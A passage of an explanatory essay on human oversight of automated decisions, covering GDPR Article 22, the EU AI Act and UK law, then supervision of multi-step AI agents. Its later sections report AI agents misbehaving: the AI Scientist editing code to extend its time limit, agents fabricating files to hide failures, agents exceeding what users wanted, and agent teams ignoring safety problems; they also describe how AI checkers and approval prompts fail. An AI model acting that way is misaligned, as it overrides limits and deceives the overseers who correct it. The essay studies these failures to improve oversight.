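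Suppose a company supplies the invented school's labels, and a label decides who gets a place in the support programme. If teachers sign without reading, both approaches point to an automated decision. If teachers read every file and still agree with 98 percent of the labels, a parent would probably lose under the Amsterdam court's reasoning but might have a case under SCHUFA. A label that leads only to a phone call home may not affect the pupil enough for Article 22 to apply. The GDPR's preamble says that decisions covered by Article 22 should not be made about children, though the authorities' guidelines don't treat that as an absolute ban.

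### Britain's "meaningful human involvement"

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU and rewrote this part in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the new text, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision results from profiling, which is the automated analysis of a person's traits or behaviour. The act leaves "meaningful" largely undefined, but ministers can make regulations on what does and doesn't qualify.

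The definition explicitly covers token reviewers, but having a reviewer now matters less. Organisations may generally make significant decisions by software alone, provided that they tell people they are doing so, let them respond and contest the outcome, and involve a human on request. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on especially sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

This gives an organisation that can't afford to review every case less reason to pretend that it does. An insurer in Cigna's position could admit that software rejects the claims and have its doctors review those of people who object. But the protection then depends on people objecting, and Cigna expected 95 percent of its patients not to.

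### Oversight under the EU's AI Act

Having a human reviewer can mean that Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't apply to a decision. Under the AI Act, by contrast, human oversight is one of the duties that come with a high-risk system. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that the European Commission's 2026 draft guidelines state explicitly that human involvement doesn't affect whether a system is high-risk, because it doesn't change what the system is for. A system that doesn't materially influence a decision may still fall outside the high-risk category, but a company can't take a system out of that category merely by adding a reviewer.

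Article 14 of the act requires companies that develop high-risk systems, which it calls providers, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. In the amended text that the Commission publishes online as European Commission's *Article 14*, the people assigned to oversight must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies
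- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely.

Most of the article is about what the overseer must be *able* to do, so a system with a working override button can satisfy it even if nobody ever presses the button. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. There, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although the law can waive this for police, border and asylum work where it would be disproportionate. The waiver weakens the act's firmest requirement in areas where a false match can do the most damage.

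The European Commission's *Article 26* separately requires organisations that use high-risk systems, which the act calls deployers, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". This would rule out a manager's ban on overrides, since an adviser under such a ban lacks authority. Whether it rules out rushed reviews is less clear, because the article sets no minimum time. A teacher with 24 seconds per label could argue that this isn't the necessary support, but a regulator or court would have to agree.

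Automation bias is the only cognitive bias the AI Act names, and Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first time an EU law has named one. They doubt that the mention will achieve much in its present form. The act requires the provider to make awareness of the bias possible, but the bias occurs among the deployer's staff. Its causes include motivation and organisation as well as design, and the provider cannot control, for example, how many files a school gives its teachers.

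Laux and Ruschemeier also argue that over-reliance on the machine is hard to prove, because proving it requires knowing what an unbiased reviewer would have decided, and for many decisions nobody knows. They suggest that the technical standards being written for the act should refer to the latest research on how people work with AI, and they ask whether the law should regulate the bias itself rather than awareness of it. Awareness seems a weak remedy, since planted errors misled even the physicians in Pakistan who had been trained in AI.

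### When the AI Act's duties apply

As of December 2026, neither article binds anyone. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them a few days before that date. The regulation attributes the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms the two main dates.

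| High-risk system | When the duties apply |
|---|---|
| Listed sensitive uses, such as education and asylum | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems for public authorities that were on the market before those dates | By 2 August 2030, or sooner if their design changes significantly |
| Other systems that were on the market before those dates | Only if their design changes significantly |

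The last row matters most. A company that sold even one unit of a model before the deadline can keep selling that model without meeting the duties, as long as the design stays the same. This spares companies the cost of reworking products already in use, but it also gives them a reason to leave old designs unchanged, even those that make oversight difficult.

A state school that introduced its software in 2025 might therefore have until August 2030 to give its teachers what Articles 14 and 26 require. The GDPR already applies, so parents can use it to argue that a teacher's signature was only a formality.

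| Rule | What it requires of the human | If the review is only a formality |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, with the 2018 guidelines | Authority and competence to change the decision, and attention to all the relevant data | The decision counts as solely automated and is lawful only on limited grounds |
| SCHUFA ruling | No set conduct; the test is how strongly the outcome depends on the score | The score itself can count as the automated decision |
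| UK act of 2025 | Meaningful involvement in taking the decision | The decision counts as solely automated, which is usually allowed with safeguards |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | The ability to understand, question, override and stop the system, with competence, training, authority and support | The provider or deployer may be breaking the law, from December 2027 at the earliest |

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

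All these rules assume that a properly equipped reviewer would make the decision better or safer. Green disputes this. He collected 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms: 23 proposed or enacted laws, eight pieces of guidance and ten documents about two disputed American risk assessment tools. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some stress that officials keep their discretion, and some require human input to be meaningful. Green argues that they share a flaw, and his argument has four steps:

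1. The policies depend on people noticing and correcting an algorithm's mistakes.
2. Most research suggests that people can't do this reliably.
3. Because the policies treat a human as a safeguard, they make it acceptable for governments to adopt algorithms that are faulty or that the public would otherwise reject.
4. When such an algorithm does harm, the agency and its supplier can pass the blame to the official who was supposed to catch the error, the role Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

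He concludes that a government should have to justify using an algorithm before adopting it, and that human oversight shouldn't count as part of the justification unless there is evidence that the oversight works.

The second step is the most open to dispute. The child welfare workers in Allegheny County and the volunteers who compared faces showed that people can detect errors in some conditions, although that doesn't guarantee fewer errors overall. Green's conclusion requires only that an agency usually has no evidence that its own staff can oversee algorithms, not that people can't.

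The third step is about how institutions behave, and it is harder to test because nobody knows which systems a government would have bought without the promise of a human in charge. In one suggestive case, the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled in 2016 that judges could consider scores from COMPAS, the program that predicts reoffending, as long as the score did not determine the sentence. The court accepted the program because judges kept their discretion, and it did not rely on any measurement of how well judges spot a bad score.

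### Justifying a system before using it

Green calls his alternative "institutional oversight". An agency would first explain in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision. A system that violates fundamental rights or can't be trusted would be rejected at this step, even with a human reviewer. The agency would also have to show evidence that the algorithm improves people's decisions and that any planned human oversight works. It would then publish the document, which the public would have to review and approve before the agency could use the algorithm.

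For the invented school, this would mean testing teachers on old files before using the software on any pupil. If the test showed that 570 labels were wrong after the teachers' review, compared with 200 from the software alone, the school could not present that review as a safeguard. It would have to change the review, limit the software to a less serious use or stop using it.

The requirement for evidence is the strongest part of the proposal, and it would expose a process like Cigna's. Public approval is a weaker test of quality. Community pressure ended Flint's use of its accurate pipe-finding tool, and a public vote might well have done the same. Green could rightly answer that the public has a right to make that choice, but then approval protects democratic control more than it protects people from errors.

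The proposal could also hold algorithms to a standard that existing practice never had to meet. If the school has to prove that software improves on its teachers, somebody should find out how often teachers are wrong without it, or a bad human process will stay in place just because it was there first.

### Mistaken assumptions and "humanwashing"

Green's criticism concerns what reviewers can do. The EDPS reaches a similar worry from the design of whole systems, and lists assumptions that organisations make about oversight and that often turn out to be false. Among them are these:

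| Assumption | Example of its failure |
|---|---|
| The system will operate only in the conditions its designers expected | In 2016, a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky, and the crash was fatal |
| The system will hand over to a human in unusual cases | Babylon Health's symptom checker, used alongside a British GP service, missed signs of heart attacks |
| Automation doesn't influence the person's judgment | Radiologists of all levels of experience did worse when an AI's suggestion was wrong |
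| A decision isn't automated if a human supervises it | Police officers in Durham frequently followed the risk tool's recommendation |
| The human has the authority to decide | Ofqual's advisory group could not change how it applied the grading algorithm |
| People and machines work better together | Boeing expected pilots to manage situations that the 737 MAX's automatic nose-down system could not, and two aircraft crashed |

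The last example doesn't fit very well, because the EDPS itself mentions that the pilots had too little training and information about the system. The crashes are better evidence against hiding a system from its operators than against combining people and machines. The list is still useful as a set of questions. For example, an organisation that can't explain how its system recognises unusual cases shouldn't promise that a human will handle them.

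Wilson and colleagues suggest why organisations keep relying on these assumptions even though they are so often wrong. Mentioning a "human in the loop" makes a system sound safe and can reduce the legal risk. Besides Article 22, they point to an EU proposal on AI liability, since withdrawn, that excluded systems in which a human played a role. A company could benefit from that exclusion by describing the human's role as vaguely as possible. Wilson and colleagues call such language "humanwashing" when the human has no evident effect.

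People keep their right of access to their data when a human takes part in a decision, so the suggestion that they lose it goes too far. Only the narrower right to learn about the logic behind an automated decision depends on Article 22. A person whose refusal was rubber-stamped can still request the data that an organisation holds about them. But they can't use the narrower right to find out how the software used that data unless they first show that the human's involvement was token.

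Wilson and colleagues want readers to ask, whenever they meet the phrase, what effect the human has on the decisions and whether there is any evidence for it. A parent could apply this test to a school that advertises "teacher-approved" labels. The school should be able to say how many labels its teachers changed, how many of those changes were right and how long each check took. But an organisation that can't produce such figures isn't necessarily deceiving anyone. The existing small studies of marking and diagnosis took researchers months, and a school may honestly believe its review works without ever having measured it.

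### Designing oversight that expects people to fail

The obvious reply to Green is that most of these failures come from bad working conditions, which an organisation can change. Someone with 1.2 seconds per case and a monthly scorecard, working without the file open, would do badly at almost any kind of review. The Cigna and Polish cases show very little about what a reviewer could do with enough time, the records and a manager who welcomed corrections.

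Johann Laux develops this reply in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023). He agrees that overseers are unreliable, because they may lack competence or have bad incentives. But democracies have long had the same problem with officials, and they built distrust into their institutions through elections, courts and divided powers instead of abolishing government. Laux derives six principles from this tradition: justification, periodic mandates, collective decisions, limits on each institution's powers, accountability before the courts, and transparency.

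At the school, these measures might require teachers to give a short reason for every decision, including approvals. A different person would check labels in a given district each year. Two people would decide on a transfer to another school. The office that bought the software would have no part in judging how well it worked. Parents could appeal to someone outside the school, and the school would publish its error and override rates.

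Each of these measures addresses a way in which review turns into a formality. For example, an office that didn't choose the software has less to lose by admitting that it is bad. But rotating the reviewers means that pupils will sometimes get one who has never met them, and personal knowledge of the pupil is the main information that teachers have and software lacks. Written reasons can become a formality too, if a teacher pastes "consistent with attendance record" 300 times. Laux's argument also rests on an analogy with democratic government, and he doesn't test whether overseers who work under these principles catch more errors.

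Laux and Green are closer than they first appear. Green rejects oversight that a policy simply assumes will work, but he explicitly doesn't want to leave governments with unsupervised algorithms. Laux assumes that overseers will fail and designs around it. Green starts earlier, and wants bad systems rejected before they reach a reviewer. Laux's principles are most useful once a system is running, when its faults may differ from any that testing revealed. A school could adopt both, but should screen the software first, as Green proposes, because even excellent reviewers can't do much with software that measures the wrong thing.

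Neither approach removes the limit on time. Suppose the school's teachers can spare 100 hours a year for checking. At three minutes a label, they can read 2,000 files. If the school has them sign all 10,000 instead, they will have 36 seconds for each and may read none of them properly. It would do better to choose the 2,000 files where a check is most likely to help, and to record which ones a teacher actually read. It should tell parents that the other 8,000 labels were automated, and give them an easy way to have a teacher read the file.

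## Overseeing AI agents that take many steps

So far, the invented school's software has produced one label per pupil. Suppose the school now buys an AI agent, a system that receives a goal, works out the steps and carries them out using other software. The school tells it to arrange support for the 1,000 flagged pupils. For each pupil, the agent takes perhaps 40 actions to read the record, write to the parents, book a tutor and change the timetable. A teacher who spent 30 seconds checking each of the 40,000 actions would need about 333 hours.

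### What changes when a system acts

Passi and Singh (2026) point out in *The Oversight Fallacy* that an agent's user hands over judgment as well as work. The user supplies a goal, and the agent turns it into a plan and then into actions. The agent can go wrong at either step. Passi and Singh call the difference between what the user asked for and what the agent does the "goal-plan-execution gap".

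Small errors add up over a long task. If each of the 40 actions has an independent 0.5 percent chance of being wrong, the agent will make at least one mistake for about 18 percent of pupils. Early mistakes are the most damaging. If the agent opens the wrong pupil's record, the letter, the tutor and the timetable will all be wrong, even though each follows logically from the record.

Some harm appears only when many acceptable actions are combined. An agent that manages a school's timetable might reasonably take one pupil out of a music lesson for maths tutoring. If it makes the same choice for 300 pupils, the school may no longer have enough musicians for an orchestra, but this would not be visible in any single timetable change. Tech Policy Press' *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* argues that AI regulation still concentrates on individual operations rather than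 the outcome they produce together. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, for example, requires effective oversight without specifying whether it should apply to each operation or to the outcome.

Agents also produce more text than people can read. Passi and Singh describe a test in which a team of five agents had to find the westernmost and easternmost US cities where presidents were born. The agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read. Even after reading such records, people often can't tell why an agent chose a tool or changed its approach.

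The reviewer may also be unable to do the work themselves. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) gives the example of an experienced developer who uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar programming language. The developer can see whether the program runs but may not recognise a flaw in it. Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing agents also erodes the skills that oversight requires, although lost skill is hard to separate from other changes, as it was in the Polish colonoscopy study.

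Passi, in *Agentic AI has a Human Oversight Problem*, goes further and argues that effective human oversight of agents is currently infeasible because of the goal-plan-execution gap, because what agents do is difficult to observe, and because judging their decisions depends on the context. This seems too strong as a claim about all agents, since someone can easily oversee an agent that renames files in a folder with a backup. It is more convincing for an agent that has access to many systems and hours of work to do.

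### Four ways to supervise an agent

| Method | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | A dangerous step, before it happens | Harm from a combination of acceptable steps, and anything the user approves out of habit |
| Approving a plan | A misunderstood goal or a bad approach, before work starts | Departures from the plan and steps it doesn't mention |
| Watching and interrupting | Visible trouble, while there is time to stop it | Very fast actions and errors that look normal |
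| Auditing afterwards | Patterns across the whole task, and a bad method behind a good result | The chance to prevent harm that has already happened |

The default action differs too: an agent that needs approval stops if nobody answers, while one that a person merely watches carries on.

### Approving each action

The best data on approvals come from Anthropic. Its coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked for permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 percent of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97 percent.

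Neither a high approval rate nor a low override rate proves carelessness. An Anthropic experiment with 1,053 paid testers provides better evidence. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The share who refused was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

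Frequent requests weaken attention because reading each command properly interrupts the user's work and rarely reveals a problem. After 50 harmless requests, users expect the next one to be harmless too. The fall from 17 to 5 percent fits this explanation, though testers who got through 50 requests may have been clicking faster from the start. The testers also had little to lose, since they weren't working on their own projects. Developers protecting their own code might do better, but they would have to do much better for approval requests to be a reliable safeguard.

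Users also avoid permission requests. By June 2026, almost half of active command-line users of Claude Code had created a standing rule that let some commands run without asking. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off altogether. An organisation that requires approval for every action may therefore find that its staff review very few of them.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend batch review, in which the agent finishes a logical unit of work and then shows all the changes together. At the school, one request per pupil would reduce 40,000 requests to 1,000. A teacher could also see whether the tutor, the letter and the timetable fit together. But reviewing one pupil at a time still wouldn't reveal the problem with the orchestra, because someone would need to see all the timetable changes at once to notice it.

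The school could also require approval only for actions it can't undo. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents using Claude, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) classed only 0.8 percent as irreversible. At that rate, the school would have 320 actions to approve, which would take 16 hours at three minutes each. But the share would be higher for this agent. Almost half of the actions in the sample came from software engineering, where people can often restore an earlier version. Anthropic counts an email to a customer as irreversible, and the school's agent would write to 1,000 families.

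### Approving a plan

Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3 percent of permission requests. This suggests that people read plans more carefully, probably because there are fewer of them and they are about what the user wants. But it doesn't show that people catch more dangers. Many may have rejected a safe plan because they preferred another approach.

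A plan also doesn't guarantee what the agent will do. Passi and Singh describe the AI Scientist, a system that Sakana AI introduced in 2024 to automate research. When its experiments ran past a time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Someone who had approved a plan to "run the experiments" would have had no warning of this. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do.

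A more detailed plan leaves less room for surprises but takes more work. Passi and Singh observed this trade-off in a computational biology laboratory that was testing agents on routine analyses. Short prompts left the agent to fill in the method itself, and it could make bad assumptions. But the scientists put so much of the method into long prompts that they wondered whether the agent's success still meant anything. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the short prompt, but the long one cost more to run.

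Technical limits are more dependable than instructions because they don't rely on the agent interpreting them correctly. The school could deny the agent access to medical records and block it from changing more than 50 timetables a day. This is the anticipatory oversight that Baum and colleagues describe, and it is useful when an agent works too fast for anyone to supervise live. However, someone has to foresee a danger to set a limit against it, and a school that hadn't thought about the orchestra wouldn't have set one to protect it.

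### Watching and interrupting

Anthropic's February 2026 study found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. Yet experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.

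Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. The rise in interruptions suggests that experienced users haven't simply stopped paying attention. But users don't necessarily interrupt to prevent harm. Their most common reason, in 32 percent of cases, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In another 17 percent, they found the agent slow, stuck or excessive. The study also doesn't show how many harmful actions experienced users missed.

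People supervised agents less on complex tasks, which are harder to check. Humans were involved in some way in 87 percent of agents' actions on the simplest tasks, but only 67 percent on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that experienced users, who give agents more independence, may take on more of the complex work.

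Claude Code partly makes up for this by asking for help. On the most complex tasks, it stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Like other forms of referral, this relies on signs of doubt, so an agent won't ask if it misunderstands the goal without any sign of doubt.

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88 percent of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). This figure measures human involvement rather than oversight. Someone who tells an agent which feature to build next has steered it, even if they would miss a security flaw in the result.

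To oversee an agent well, people need to know what to look at. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that developers have to assess agents' actions as well as their output, often across several projects and under time pressure. A scrolling record of everything the agent does is little help. In the biology laboratory, the lead researcher instead used a simple graph to check an agent's analysis of walking flies. A fly's left and right legs alternate, so if the two lines on the graph did not alternate, something had already gone wrong.

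Even a good signal may not reveal every error. If the agent moved data between two programming languages that number frames differently, every label could shift by one frame and describe the wrong moment, but the graph would still look plausible.

### Auditing afterwards

An audit of an agent's steps can reveal mistakes that don't show in its final answer. In another of the laboratory's tests, the agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those results across the group, but it used one fly to represent all of them. By chance, that fly was close to the group average, so the answer was within the permitted margin and initially passed. The researchers found the shortcut only when they examined how the agent had reached its answer. On another set of flies, the same method could have given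 a badly wrong result.

People often don't look that closely at an agent's work. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had an error that made the automatic checks fail, and in two it had a "silent" error that the checks didn't detect. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, and they could read, test and change the code before handing it over.

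Participants fixed only 28 of 71 silent errors. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the program met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, but programming skill did. Beginners fixed about 17 percent of the silent errors and advanced programmers 57 percent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

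Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the code, so this doesn't prove that looking longer would have helped the others. A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 silent errors when the task came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The samples are small, but these results suggest that one bad experience won't keep a reviewer careful for weeks.

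An audit done after the code is running or the letters have gone out may also be too late. It can still protect the next group of pupils, but the school then needs records that connect each result to the steps behind it, since few auditors will read thousands of words per case.

### Using AI to review AI

If people can't read everything an agent does, another AI model can read it for them. The second model might criticise the work, summarise it or block dangerous actions by itself. An early example is *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), in which Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise code written by AI. The critic caught more errors than paid human reviewers but also reported errors that didn't exist. People working with the critic caught about as many errors as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones. AI-assisted review aims for this kind of result,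 with the model searching for errors and the person judging what it finds.

Anthropic's newer system, "auto mode", gives the person a smaller role. In August 2026, Anthropic began making it the default for many Claude Code users. A second model checks risky types of action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. The agent then tries to find a safer way, and the user has to step in only if the agent is repeatedly blocked or requests permission.

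Anthropic ran this check on the 1,053 dangerous commands from its experiment. The check blocked 937 of them, or 89 percent, while the testers refused 143. It missed only six of the commands that testers refused, so requiring human approval as well would have raised the total blocked to just 943. It would also have interrupted everyone constantly.

The check did less well in an earlier evaluation, where it missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The check raised false alarms on only 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions. Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode might leave someone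 who already reviews every action carefully worse off, and that it shouldn't replace careful human review of critical infrastructure.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work.

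The main objection to AI-assisted review is that it still requires trusting an AI. A teacher who relied on the agent now relies on the checker, which may miss the same errors, particularly if the same company trained both. A teacher who reads a summary can object only to what the summary includes. Passi and Singh warn that an agent's account of its own reasoning is often incomplete or wrong, so auditors shouldn't depend on it.

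Agents may also adapt to their reviewers. Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop in which tired people approve whatever sounds confident, developers treat approval as a sign of success, and training then makes the next model sound more confident. They also cite research in which agents concealed failures, for instance by fabricating files. The feedback loop is a prediction they have not measured, but it gives developers a good reason to check whether approvals were deserved before training an agent on them.

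Moving the problem can still be worthwhile if the new one is easier to test. A developer can run a checker on thousands of known dangerous actions and repeat the test after every change. The checker also doesn't get tired, and in Anthropic's experiment its performance did not fall as sessions got longer. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the checker so that the agent can't talk it into approving something. A developer could also use another developer's checker and have people compare some of the checker's summaries with the original records.

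A checker is least useful where people disagree about the goal. It could find every letter that the school's agent sent to the wrong address, but it is up to the school and its families to decide whether extra maths is worth losing the orchestra.

### When a team of agents leaves safety to no one

Organisations increasingly divide long tasks among several agents, which creates a problem that human committees also have. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same jobs to single agents and to teams of nine, each with a project manager and eight programmers. All the agents in a team used the same Claude model.

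One job was to build software that decides whether to treat hospital patients for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95 percent of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Treating only 27 of them, the fewest that would meet the first target, and discharging everyone else would cost an average of $1,445. The agents could not meet both targets, so they had to choose between saving lives and staying within budget.

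Teams of agents generally made worse choices than single agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's software had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. But the gap didn't consistently grow with capability. In a second job, building a news recommender that had to balance readership against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, at 3 points.

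Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete system or find that it missed patients. When they did find the problem, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to another agent. Differences in whether agents tested the system, found the problem and tried to fix it statistically accounted for 84 percent of the single agents' advantage. The evidence was weaker for the news recommender, where these differences consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

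Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when their instructions emphasised safety, and neither did a group chat. The most reliable remedy was to have the project manager write a document setting out what safety required of the whole system, and to make one agent safety lead, with authority to change any part of the system. On the sepsis task, this brought teams back to about the level of single agents. It also helped with the news recommender, though only partly for one model.

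The experiment used only Claude models, and the safety lead was an agent, so it doesn't show that a human lead would do as well. It does suggest that a human supervisor should check the complete system as well as its parts. Someone who approved the eight pieces of the sepsis software separately might find nothing wrong with any of them, because the failure would show only when the whole system ran on patients' records. Similarly, if the school uses one agent for tutoring, another for timetables and a third for letters, someone with the authority to make changes has to look at how all three together have affected a pupil's week.

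### What developers promise

Developers often say the user is in charge. Passi and Singh report that when OpenAI announced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users "you're always in control" because the system would ask permission before important actions and they could interrupt it. But given how people respond to permission requests, most users can't exercise as much control as that suggests.

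Microsoft has proposed rules for the models themselves. Its draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which THE Journal described in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), puts human control above capability, autonomy and finishing the task. Models must accept being shut down, and they must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Under the second rule, the AI Scientist should have stopped at its time limit and reported that the experiment was unfinished. That rule would be an improvement because it wouldn't depend on a person noticing the workaround. But as of September 2026, Microsoft had not used the draft in training. A revised version is meant to guide development from 2027, and only tests will show whether models follow it when breaking a rule would get the job done.

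Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has also argued that companies should plan for models that don't behave as intended. According to The Next Web's *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks* (2026), he wants them to treat an advanced model like a powerful employee who might make mistakes or be compromised, and to ensure that an authorised person can always stop it in the middle of a task.

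This is a sensible minimum, but the person must also realise that the agent needs stopping, and stopping it must help. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that emergency switches and attempts to reverse an agent's work may fail when its actions are irreversible. Stopping an agent halfway can also cause harm. If the school's agent has cancelled lessons for 300 pupils but booked tutors for only 120, stopping it leaves 180 pupils with neither lessons nor tutors.

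The school could avoid this by making the agent book each tutor before it cancels a lesson. It would also have to decide who may stop the agent and make sure that person is available whenever it runs. If the agent works overnight while the only authorised person is asleep, nobody can stop it until morning. Passi and Singh recommend that organisations decide in advance who can halt an agent, withdraw its access or order it to redo the work, and give those people the time and training to do so.
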